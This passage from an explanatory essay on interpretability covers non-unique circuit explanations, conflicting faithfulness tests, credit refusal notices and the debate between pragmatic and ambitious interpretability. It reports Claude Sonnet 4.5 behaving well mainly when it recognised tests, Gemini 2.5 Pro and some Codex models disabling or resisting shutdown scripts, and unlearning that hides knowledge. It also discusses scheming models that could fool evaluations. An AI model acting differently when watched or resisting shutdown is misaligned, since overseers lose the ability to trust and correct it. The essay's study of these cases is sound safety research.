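|---|---|---|---|
| A only | Yes | Yes | No |
| B only | Yes | No | Yes |
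| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If we only switch off the rest of the network, all three circuits pass. Choosing the simplest discards the correct circuit and leaves a tie between A and B. No reasonable preference can break the tie, since swapping A and B gives the same network. Only the correct circuit passes when we set each copy to 1. Stricter tests can therefore leave a single explanation, but only if we know which interventions to try. In a large network, a second route might operate only on inputs that nobody has thought to test.

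Some rival explanations may pass all the same tests. Méloux and colleagues point to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different entities but make identical predictions. If two accounts of a network were related like this, a realist could say they were one explanation in two notations. The realist could then still claim that the network has a unique explanation, but that claim would be much less informative.

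### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Researchers knew about convincing but false explanations before they began counting them. In 2021 Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that a neuron in the language model BERT could seem to represent one concept in one collection of texts and a different concept in another. In 2023 Makelov and colleagues warned that changing a pattern in a model's activations can produce the expected output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Defenders of the method replied that people could still use its explanations to predict and control the model.

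Random networks, like the one in the film-review demonstration, give a cleaner test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also cites work in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in random transformers, and in which causal methods "explained" random networks. It proposes running the same analysis on a trained network and on $B$ random ones. If $r$ of the random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

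$$p = \frac{1 + r}{B + 1}$$

With 20 random networks, none of which does as well, $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper applies this test to three kinds of earlier findings, using 100 random networks for each. In each case, researchers had used a simple classifier or regression to try to read information from a model's activations.

| Information | Result |
|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | Every layer of BERT beat guessing, but none significantly beat the random networks |
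| Parts of speech | Only the middle layers beat the random networks |
| The location of a named place | The final layers of a small language model clearly beat the random networks |

In the location test, the researchers randomised the layers but kept the model's learned word representations, which alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. A comparison with guessing would have credited the later layers with information that was already in those representations.

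A random control can show that a network has learned something relevant, but not which of two learned mechanisms the network uses. It therefore would not have helped decide between the matrix and coset explanations.

The control also has to suit the claim. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small language model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. This shows that the model needed the selected neurons, but not that they held information about the answer. When Yavuz gave them the values they had on questions about other cities, almost nothing changed. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so there was no sign that they carried anything about the particular city.

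### Spare neurons in language models

Yavuz then tested how many different groups of neurons could produce one effect. Goodfire had reported that removing 18 neurons from a language model changed its answer to a *Lion King* riddle from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz ran similar experiments on three smaller models rather than testing those 18 neurons. The questions took two steps, such as identifying Simba as the main character and then Scar as the answer. Yavuz took 12 neurons and, for each of their 4,096 subsets, replaced the activations with their values from the first step alone.

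Replacing all 12 neurons made the models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, and replacing random neurons never did. But replacing between one and eight of the 12 was usually enough, and in 17 of the 28 cases, replacing either of two groups with no neurons in common had the same effect.

These groups need not be rival mechanisms. The neurons' effects were roughly additive, so any group with a large enough total effect could change the answer. This would also explain why alternative groups were more common when the model's confidence in its answer was lower (13 of 15 cases, against 4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the cutoff between lower and higher confidence after seeing some of the results. If so, saying that four particular neurons caused the answer would be a misleading summary of many small contributions.

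It is still unclear how often different circuits amount to different explanations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that changing the inputs produced circuits that had different parts but were functionally interchangeable, in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the researchers' analysis choices instead and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. If two circuits are interchangeable, choosing the wrong one may do little harm, but otherwise presenting only one hides a choice that readers should know about.

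### Models that predict alike

Several models can also make similar predictions for different reasons. Statisticians call such a group a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. A bank choosing between two equally accurate models might want an explanation to show whether either relies on gender.

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, tested whether scores for explanations would help. They used ten models rigged to base decisions about credit or crime on a person's gender or race, but to behave differently on artificial inputs unlike any real person. Two popular explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, rely on such inputs, so the rigging could lead them to identify a harmless feature instead.

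Older scores have the same weakness. They change the features that an explanation ranks as important, or those it ranks as unimportant, and measure how much the model's output changes. One of these scores failed to rate the honest explanation higher for three of the ten models, and another failed for seven. Rawal and colleagues' own score, AXE, rated it higher for all ten. If an explanation ranks race as the most important feature, AXE finds real people who are similar in race, ignoring everything else about them, and checks whether the model's decisions about them predict its decision in this case.

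This is a useful defence against rigged models, but it doesn't fully solve the problem in the paper's title. AXE uses only the data and the model's predictions on them, so if two models agree on every person in the data, any explanation gets the same score for both. Suppose one bank model uses income and another uses postcode, but they make the same decision for everyone in the bank's records. AXE would rate "income" equally highly for both.

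To tell them apart, someone would have to look inside the models or test them on a rich applicant from a poor area. AXE deliberately ignores invented applicants to avoid being fooled. So the bank's choice of test depends on whether it expects rich people from poor areas to apply.

### What to do with the survivors

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as an estimate, like a figure from an opinion poll. Researchers would first state which questions $q$ the explanation should answer and how often each matters, which explanations $e$ they will consider, and how they will measure an error, $D$. They would then look for the explanation with the lowest average error:

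$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ \text{answer from } e)\big]$$

Once researchers have made these choices, the network determines which explanations do best. If several tie, the researchers should report them all, with the uncertainty in each error.

Reporting every explanation that passes the tests is more honest than picking one, and it works well when the set is small. Nobody would read a list of 45,702 explanations, so researchers would have to report what they have in common. The set can also leave out the true explanation. In 2023, a careful report on the permutation networks might have listed only the matrix account and the coset account, and it would have missed the explanation that Wu and colleagues found a year later.

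Méloux and colleagues suggest that we may not need a unique explanation if the ones we have let us predict and control the model. Whether that is enough depends on what the explanation is for. In the network with two copies of its input, all three circuits predict the output perfectly, so any of them will do for prediction. But the choice of circuit matters to someone who wants to stop the network from responding to its input. If they believe the "A only" circuit and delete A, the network will behave as before because B still works.

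Which disagreements are worth resolving can depend on the interpreter's goal. If every surviving explanation leads to the same action, there is no practical need to choose between them. If they lead to different actions, the most useful next experiment is one in which they predict different results.

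## What if tests of faithfulness rank explanations differently?

When rival explanations pass the same tests, researchers can't tell which is right. Two reasonable tests of faithfulness can also rank explanations of the same output differently, even when researchers run both tests correctly.

This problem is easiest to see with explanations that mention only a model's inputs. These include input attributions, which score every input, and highlights, which pick out some inputs, such as a few words in a review, without scoring them. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) ask how an auditor should choose between tests that disagree about such explanations, in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*.

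### Three tests and a reversal

Let $s(x)$ be the score a model gives its own answer on input $x$, such as the probability of a disease. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two tests for a highlight $R$. One shows the model only the highlighted inputs, $x^R$, and the other shows it everything else, $x^{\setminus R}$:

$$\text{Sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^R), \qquad \text{Comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

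Sufficiency is how far the score falls when the model is given only the highlight, so a low number is good. Comprehensiveness is how far the score falls when the highlight is removed, so a high number is good.

Suppose a medical model has three inputs. A and B are X-rays that show the same shadow, and C is a blood test.

| Inputs the model sees | Score |
|---|---|
| A, B and C; A and C; or B and C | 0.9 |
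| A; B; or A and B | 0.7 |
| C | 0.2 |
| None | 0.1 |

A patient has all three inputs, and the model's score is 0.9. One explanation highlights A and another highlights C.

| Highlight | Score with only this input | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without this input | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

A scores higher than C on sufficiency, and C scores higher on comprehensiveness. The model gets most of the way to its answer from A alone, but A isn't necessary, because B can replace it. C is weak evidence on its own, but nothing can replace it.

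Infidelity, a test for attributions, comes from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. It treats the attribution $\phi$ as a prediction of how the score will change when someone alters the input by $I$, and averages the squared error over many alterations:

$$\text{Infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi \cdot I - [\,s(x) - s(x - I)\,]\big)^2\Big]$$

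The result depends on which alterations we try. If we remove one input at a time from the medical model, the score doesn't change without A or without B, but falls by 0.2 without C, so the perfect attribution gives 0 to A and B and 0.2 to C. If we remove two at a time, the score falls by 0.7 when we remove A and B, and by 0.2 when we remove either of the other pairs. The perfect attribution is then 0.35 for A, 0.35 for B and −0.15 for C. C is the only important input in the first test but has negative importance in the second, although adding C never lowers this model's score.

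Yeh and colleagues proved that several popular attribution methods each give the best possible explanation for some choice of alterations. They presented this as an advantage, since one formula could cover many methods. But it also means a method can rank first because the tester chose the alterations that suit it.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these three tests can rank explanations in opposite orders. In their example, a model has four inputs, and three attributions of the same output each score best on a different test.

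Similar reversals occur with real models. DeYoung and colleagues compared two ways of scoring words on seven sets of texts, using either the model's attention or gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to small changes in each word. Gradients did better on comprehensiveness for all seven sets, but attention did better on sufficiency for five of them. Most of the differences in sufficiency were small, about 0.01. A third method, LIME, beat the other two on both tests for six of the seven sets, so an auditor who could use LIME would usually have had no conflict to resolve.

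### What each test checks

Shanklin and colleagues describe a test of faithfulness using three choices:

- **Which comparisons to make.** A test compares the original input $x$ with altered versions of it. Let $\nu$ be the rule for choosing these comparisons, $\omega$.
- **What counts as success.** A rule $\ell$ assesses the model's response to each comparison. For example, it may reward a large fall in the score.
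- **How to combine the results.** A rule $\mathcal{A}$, usually an average, turns the assessments into one number.

The faithfulness of an explanation $e$ is then

$$\text{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega; s)\big]$$

They call this formula the faithfulness functional. To keep the three choices separate, they require that the comparisons be chosen without looking at further model scores, and that success depend only on the scores for the original and altered inputs. They rewrote eight published tests in this form, and each rewritten test ranks explanations exactly as the published one does. The tests fall into three families.

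| Family | Tests | What a good explanation does |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Infidelity; faithfulness correlation | Its numbers predict or track changes in the score |
| Dependence | Comprehensiveness; area over the perturbation curve; prediction gap on important features | It names inputs that change the score when someone disturbs them |
| Retained support and invariance | Sufficiency; insertion; prediction gap on unimportant features | It names inputs that keep the score high, or leaves out inputs that hardly matter |

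Tests in the same family can still disagree. Comprehensiveness removes one set of inputs, while the area over the perturbation curve removes the top-ranked inputs step by step and averages the drops in the score. The prediction gap on important features treats any change in the score as a success, whether the score rises or falls. If deleting a highlighted word makes the model more confident, the highlight's rating goes up on the prediction gap but down on comprehensiveness.

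### One requirement with a gap in it

Shanklin and colleagues argue that all eight tests express the same requirement, that an explanation's claims about the model's behaviour must be accurate. But we can't check a claim's accuracy until we know what the claim is, and we can't tell that from a highlight alone. Highlighting A could mean that the model needs A, which is false for the medical model, or that A alone is nearly enough, which is true. An attribution is similarly ambiguous, because it could be a prediction of changes in the score, a ranking of the inputs or just a selection of the top few. The faithfulness requirement is therefore incomplete until people decide what an explanation claims, which comparisons the claim covers and how strictly it must hold.

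Shanklin and colleagues reject two other accounts of why the tests rank explanations differently. One is that the tests use competing concepts of faithfulness, much as people who disagree about fairness may have different ideas of what fairness is. The researchers reply that all eight tests use the same standard of accuracy, the model's scores on the original and altered inputs.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because their framework admits only tests that use this standard. Under one rival concept they describe, which is close to explanatory faithfulness, an explanation is faithful if the model's internal computation runs through it. A researcher who holds that view would say all eight tests measure the wrong thing. Their argument shows that the eight tests share a concept of faithfulness, but not that everyone who studies faithfulness shares it.

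Shanklin and colleagues argue that the tests define different quantities, so they could disagree even if everyone measured perfectly. The other account is that the tests disagree because of measurement error, as two thermometers may when one is faulty. The medical model supports Shanklin and colleagues, because we know all its scores exactly and the tests still rank different highlights highest.

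In practice, the two kinds of disagreement can be hard to separate. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) studied a deletion test for image models, which replaces the pixels an explanation ranks highest and measures how quickly the model's score falls. The study compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images, and their ranking depended heavily on whether the replacement was black, an average colour, random noise or something else.

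Tests of faithfulness can disagree partly because they measure different things. Take a model whose score is $3x_1 + x_2$, with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 10$. Setting an input to zero lowers the score by 3 for $x_1$ and by 10 for $x_2$, so $x_2$ seems more important. Adding noise of 0.5 to an input changes the score by 1.5 for $x_1$ and by 0.5 for $x_2$, so $x_1$ seems more important. Zeroing measures how much an input contributes to the score, and adding noise measures how sensitive the score is to that input. Picard and colleagues proved that, even for linear models, zeroing and adding noise favour different attribution methods.

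They also found a problem that looks more like measurement error. A half-erased photograph may be unlike anything in the model's training data, so the model may respond to the picture's strangeness as well as to the missing information. None of the existing replacements they tested for the erased parts removed the information well while keeping the images fairly normal. A better replacement would reduce this error, but researchers would still have to decide whether to ask about contribution or sensitivity.

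According to *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), Chan and colleagues found that sufficiency and comprehensiveness were better than other tests at telling real explanations from random ones. This is a reason to trust both tests, but it doesn't show which to follow when they disagree about two explanations that are both better than random. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects the two tests for differences in how much information each attribution method removes. The corrected scores still separate methods that find a small amount of sufficient evidence from methods that find most of the evidence.

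*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly points out that many attribution methods compute different quantities, so it would be strange if they agreed. It recommends checking that two methods address the same question before drawing any conclusion from their disagreement.

### What readers take a highlight to mean

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg objected to treating faithfulness as all or nothing and asked for a graded measure. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they called the faithfulness requirement itself "vague and incomplete".

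Their main example was a type of model with two parts. A selector picks some words from a text, and a predictor sees only those words and gives the answer. Researchers regarded the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor had seen nothing else.

Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out that the selector could make the decision itself. For example, a review might call a film about the history of Iran interesting but say the reviewer was disappointed by its short length. The selector might decide that the review is negative because it mentions Iran, then pass on only the word "disappointed". The predictor saw only this word, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the word was the reason for the answer.

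The selector could even encode its answer in the positions of the words it picks. To see whether this was possible, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another model to predict the answer from the positions alone. For one design, this model scored 69% on film reviews, where guessing would score 50%. As they say, this doesn't prove that the original predictor used the positions, but nothing in the design prevented it.

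Jacovi and Goldberg listed claims that a reader might take a highlight to make, and grouped the plausible ones into two kinds. A highlight can be a summary, which someone makes before reaching a decision and which contains everything the decision needs. It can also be evidence, which someone picks out afterwards to support a decision based on the whole text. The two-part models could not guarantee either kind. They proposed that the model should instead answer from the full text, select some words, and check that it gives the same answer from those words alone. This guarantees that the highlight is evidence for the answer, though not that it is all the evidence.

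Jacovi and Goldberg complete the requirement with what people expect an explanation to mean, which they say depends on the task and the use. Shanklin and colleagues agree that the claim needs completing, but ask what justifies one reading over another. Their question matters because readers' expectations may conflict or be unreasonable. In some settings, the law also limits what an explanation may claim.

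### Why was this loan refused?

In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit must give the "principal reasons" or tell the person that they can ask for them. The rules are in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes an official interpretation, and the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* covers these notices:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
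- The notice must not leave out any principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car was a reason, the notice must say so, even if the connection with creditworthiness is unclear.
- The notice doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough.
- There is no required number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help.

*Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, explains that a lender can't just say the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. But according to *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019), neither the Act nor the regulation defines a principal reason well.

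The notices are meant to help applicants correct mistakes and improve their chances, and to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain themselves. In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B to remove the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking policy could be unlawful because of its effects on a protected group. The change took effect in July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Shanklin and colleagues note that the change kept the notice requirement and the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic.

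Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed a way to choose the reasons when a model makes the decision, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, assume that the model estimates the probability $p$ that an applicant will default, and that the bank refuses anyone above a threshold. They measure risk in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The procedure has four steps:

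1. Choose a reference applicant whom the bank would approve.
2. Group closely related inputs into factors, such as several measures of late payments.
3. Starting from the reference applicant, switch the factors to the refused applicant's values one at a time, and record how much each switch changes the risk. Average each factor's effect over every possible order. This is its Baseline Shapley, or B-Shap, contribution.
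4. Give the factors with the largest contributions as the reasons.

Nair and colleagues tried this on simulated data for 50,000 customers, with a threshold of 25%. One refused applicant had a 29.4% risk of default, compared with 1.6% for the reference applicant. The length of the applicant's credit history accounted for 59% of the difference in log-odds, and recent credit inquiries for 36%, so these would be the reasons on the notice.

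Shanklin and colleagues show that this procedure always picks the notice that scores best on a version of faithfulness correlation, a test that replaces the applicant's values for groups of factors with the reference applicant's. A notice scores well if the risk tends to fall further when the group includes more of the factors the notice names. This result lets them ask whether the test suits the purpose of the notice.

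### Which applicant to compare with

Nair and colleagues allow any approved applicant as the reference. They discuss an applicant with nearly perfect values, one with values at a chosen percentile, and the closest point at which the bank would approve the application. Their example uses the 75th percentile for each input.

The choice of reference applicant can change which reasons a notice lists. Suppose an applicant's short credit history adds 3 to the log-odds compared with an excellent applicant, but only 0.5 compared with someone who barely qualified. Late payments add 2 in the first comparison and 1.5 in the second. A notice with one reason would list credit history if the reference is excellent, and late payments if the reference barely qualified. Both notices would be accurate about their own comparison.

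Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the threshold. The notice is supposed to explain why the bank refused the applicant rather than approving them, and applicants want to know where they fell short of approval, not how they differ from an ideal customer. Nair and colleagues' example supports this. The refused applicant was 3.24 above the reference in log-odds but only 0.22 above the threshold, so about 93% of the difference that the procedure divided up was between the reference applicant and someone who would just have qualified.

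Shanklin and colleagues also cite the official interpretation, which accepts comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score. But the same passage accepts comparison with the average of all applicants. The regulation permits a reference near the threshold but doesn't favour it, so the case for using one depends mainly on the purpose of the notice.

### How to divide a shared effect

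B-Shap's treatment of factors that act together is harder to justify. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to an applicant's log-odds, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of other factors. B-Shap splits the joint effect equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries.

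But correcting either interacting factor would reduce the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the bank had recorded the applicant's use of credit wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem but could miss factors that matter. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing.

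| When the penalty of 4 applies | B-Shap contribution of each factor | Fall in log-odds from correcting one factor |
|---|---|---|
| Only if both factors are bad | 2 | 4 |
| If either factor is bad | 2 | 0 |

B-Shap gives the same answer in both cases, although an applicant would need to do different things in each. The other ranking distinguishes the cases, but in the second it would attribute none of the penalty to either factor, even though the two cause it together. The law requires the actual principal reasons but doesn't specify how to divide a joint effect, and Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open. A notice could state that two factors mattered in combination, which would probably help the applicant more than either ranking.

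Grouping inputs also affects the result. For another applicant in Nair and colleagues' example, the share for credit history rose from 26.5% to 30.2% when they grouped the other inputs, although credit history itself stayed the same. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) adds that a large contribution from a group doesn't show which input to name. If the group covers credit cards, the problem could be a high balance, a low limit or heavy use of the limit. The contributions always add up exactly to the difference in risk, but the paper points out that this doesn't show the reference was appropriate.

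### What the user's purpose can settle

In the medical example, the model's score is 0.7 when it sees only A, and removing C lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.7. Both statements are facts about the model, so they are true for everyone, but a reader's purpose helps determine which kind of claim to test. A doctor who wants to know whether one X-ray would have been nearly enough should use sufficiency, and a doctor who wants to know which input the model couldn't replace should use comprehensiveness.

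Faithfulness therefore depends on goals, much as answers to why-questions do. A claim such as "this method is 90% faithful" is also incomplete until someone says what the test compared and what counted as success.

Knowing an explanation's purpose doesn't always settle which test to use. Applicants may want to know what to change, while a regulator may want to know whether the bank used a protected characteristic. The bank, which writes the notice, may prefer the least embarrassing reasons. If it could try several reference applicants and keep the one that gave the most innocent-looking reasons, it could mislead people even though every comparison it reported was accurate. Choosing the test before seeing the results, and publishing the choice with the reasons for it, would make this harder.

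Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusions to input attributions and highlights, and to tests that change the inputs of a fixed model. Their formula doesn't cover tests that retrain the model without certain inputs, or explanations that describe the model's internal steps. But a similar ambiguity probably affects circuits. In the network that copied its input to two places, a circuit with only one copy was sufficient to produce the right output but not necessary.

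## Should explanations be judged by their results or by the understanding they give?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability disagree about what their explanations should achieve, whereas the law helps to define the purpose of a bank's refusal notice. Some want explanations that solve problems people already have, such as finding out why a model ignored an instruction. Others want to understand how networks work and expect that knowledge to lead to solutions.

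### The case for results

The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind used to aim for a near-complete account of how a network works. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains why the team replaced this aim with what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team wants the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) to go well, and doubts that this requires complete understanding.

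Nobody can test a method on models that don't exist yet, so the team uses proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the goal researchers care about. They judge a proxy task by asking whether success at it would make them believe they were closer to that goal.

They learned this from their work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. They had measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder reconstructed a model's activations with a given number of features. The scores improved, but nobody could say how low the error had to be before an autoencoder was useful for anything.

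The team learned more from proxy tasks. They had predicted that a classifier built from a few autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary classifier, but it mostly didn't. Autoencoders also did poorly at making models forget information. (Ayonrinde and Jaburi count both uses among the method's successes, so the evidence is mixed.) Autoencoders were better at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that indicate whether a model has information about a particular person. The team concluded that the method was useful but didn't deserve so much of the field's effort.

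Their main example of success comes from Anthropic. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the model's rate of misbehaviour on the existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and when it recognised one, it chose the most ethical action. Anthropic's researchers found a steering vector for this recognition, a pattern they could subtract from the model's activations to weaken it. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did not beat this simple method.

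The 8% is hard to interpret because the pattern might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would have caused the misbehaviour instead of uncovering it. Nanda and colleagues mention this possibility but don't think it happened. To rule it out, someone would have to know what the pattern represents, so even this practical result depends partly on understanding the model.

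The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and had been told that it would soon shut down. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and shut down. When they changed the prompt to give shutdown absolute priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need to look at its activations.

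That explanation applies to Gemini but may not apply to other models. When researchers at Palisade made the same change to the prompt, some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted.

### Explanations that change a decision

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability has enough methods but lacks shared standards for success. The paper calls work actionable if its insights about a model guide actions towards a goal outside interpretability, such as better performance or safety. It defines an action as a decision that a person would not otherwise have made.

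Work is more actionable when it is more concrete about what someone should do and offers more evidence that doing it helps. A paper that only suggests its findings might be useful for safety does badly on both measures, unlike one that gives a procedure for correcting a false fact inside a model and shows that the procedure works.

The proposed tests depend on who will act on the explanation. Developers who want to change a model need to know whether a method beats ordinary alternatives such as rewording the prompt, whether it works on other models, and whether it leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged. A doctor needs an explanation that is understandable, stays the same when the case barely changes, and leads to better decisions. Regulators need to know whether a method makes oversight practical, for instance by making an audit cheaper than stopping a model's release.

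Interpretability methods often do no better than ordinary alternatives. Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench, a benchmark on which prompting and further training often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that the individual neurons they selected generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A classifier is therefore probably the better choice when labelled examples are available, though the neurons could help when there are none.

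The definition of an action seems slightly too strict. Suppose an audit could have stopped a release but finds nothing wrong, and the company goes ahead as planned. The audit didn't change any decision, so on a literal reading it wasn't actionable, even though it was worth doing. The value of information avoids this problem because it averages over everything the audit might have found.

Orgad and colleagues also say that a successful application is evidence that an insight is about the model rather than an artefact of the analysis. This is true of some applications but not all, since highlighting random words also helped people spot fake hotel reviews.

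### The case for understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) defends the older goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, gives two main reasons.

First, understanding makes it easier to find out what is going on. A programmer can look for a bug by printing a few values, but each run shows only a little, and the resulting picture may be misleading. A debugger lets the programmer inspect the program as it runs, and often exposes wrong assumptions they didn't know they were making. Gao expects understanding a network to help in the same way, especially when different hypotheses predict the same outward behaviour. For example, a scheming model might behave exactly like an honest one until it has an opportunity to act.

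The second reason is that future AI may be very different from current models. If researchers don't know why a safety method works, they can't tell when it will stop working. Gao compares relying on such a method to fixing software by changing settings that sound relevant until the fault goes away.

Gao thinks ambitious research can still make measurable progress. Researchers can replace a model's activations with the values their explanation predicts, then check how much worse the model performs. They can also delete everything outside a proposed circuit and see whether the behaviour remains. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers use weaker tests and try to make them stricter over time.

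Researchers have made progress on the weaker ones. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison isn't quite fair, as Gao acknowledges, because the team trained new models designed to be easy to interpret. Someone who needs to explain an existing model can't yet use this result.

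A reply to Gao's post questions whether full understanding is possible, because a large model contains far more detail than any person could hold in mind. Even someone who only wanted to answer particular questions, with plenty of time for each, would need to know about the whole network to be certain that nothing elsewhere in it overturns their answer. The reply adds that if people settle for fairly reliable answers, it isn't clear how the ambitious programme differs from the pragmatic one.

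This is a strong objection to the idea that researchers will one day understand models completely, but it isn't a reason to stop trying to understand more. An explanation that covers half of a mechanism could still reveal that a safety method works for the wrong reason.

### Can anyone foresee what will be useful?

Another argument for understanding is that the most valuable discoveries are hard to plan. One critic of the pragmatic approach asks us to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how a theory of mechanics or evolution would change the world before they had the theory. The critic argues that limiting them to plans likely to work within ten years would have made things worse. According to Orgad and colleagues, the interpretability researcher David Bau similarly defends curiosity by arguing that nobody yet knows which techniques will lead to useful insights.

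In interpretability, too, explanations have led to practical work later. A 2021 paper proposed that certain layers of a language model work like a memory that looks up stored values. It didn't recommend any particular action, but it later helped others develop ways to edit facts in models. Research on "induction heads", parts of a network that help it continue patterns from earlier in a text, influenced the design of a new type of network called Mamba.

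These cases show that work without an immediate use can become useful later, but not how often this happens, because people remember the discoveries that turned out to matter and forget the rest.

Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research might produce the biggest breakthroughs, and they want part of the field to keep doing it. But they think its appeal already draws too many researchers. Their own rule for exploratory projects is to follow curiosity for a fixed period, often about two weeks, and then look for a proxy task that the findings help with. A researcher who can't find one may extend the period once.

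Their standard for a proxy task is broad enough to include predicting that a certain change to the model will have a certain effect. For example, a researcher could predict that replacing Texas with California will make the model answer "Sacramento." So both sides agree that researchers should test their understanding. They disagree mainly about how long to continue work that has no foreseeable use, which depends partly on how soon they expect dangerous AI. Someone who expects it in three years has little reason to start a ten-year project, however promising.

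### When a proxy stops tracking its goal

Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. Suppose researchers test a lie detector on a model that writes "I should lie now" before it lies. A detector that only looks for such admissions would get a perfect score but miss any model that lies without announcing it.

Shone and Dunlap found what seems to be a real case of a misleading proxy. Some developers train models to forget dangerous knowledge about hacking, and measure success by how badly the models then do on a set of questions. The scores fell as intended, but most of the methods Shone and Dunlap tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so someone might still be able to recover it. Shone and Dunlap used the models' neurons to help show how this happens, so looking inside the models helped expose the problem.

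Nanda and colleagues anticipate the objection. They tell researchers to keep the real goal in mind and to ask regularly how a method could do well on the proxy without advancing that goal. They also recommend testing the method on different data and replacing the proxy if it no longer tracks the goal.

This is good advice when the goal can sometimes be observed. A hospital can eventually find out whether a diagnosis was right and adjust its tests. The advice is harder to follow when the goal is to catch a future model that hides its aims, because nobody will have a confirmed example to check the proxy against. Researchers would then have to rely on a theory of how such a model works, and this is where Gao's case for understanding is strongest.

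Ambitious researchers have the same problem because they use proxies too. For example, they delete everything outside a circuit, measure how well the model performs, and use the result as a proxy for whether people understand the circuit. Gao expects researchers to find flaws in these measures and replace them, and Nanda and colleagues give almost the same answer.

### Leaving the understanding to a machine

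A middle position is to have AI systems do most of the understanding. Researchers would choose a task that requires knowing how a network works inside, such as predicting what will happen if someone switches off certain neurons. They would train an AI assistant on a huge number of examples until it was better at the task than any person, and design it so that people could access what it had learned.

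In one such system, the first part of the assistant compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts. The second part uses only this list to answer questions about the model's behaviour. People can read the list, and they can often check the answers by watching what the model does.

This approach gives researchers a measurable task, as the pragmatists want, and rewards a detailed understanding of the network, as the ambitious researchers want. But people would get only the part of the assistant's detailed understanding that it conveys to them. Whether they understand the model then depends on whether that part is true.

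### Explaining activations in plain English

Anthropic has built a tool with a similar design, in which the part that people read is ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe two modules that both start as copies of the language model they are meant to explain:

- The activation verbaliser takes the model's activations at one word or word fragment, and writes a few short paragraphs about them.
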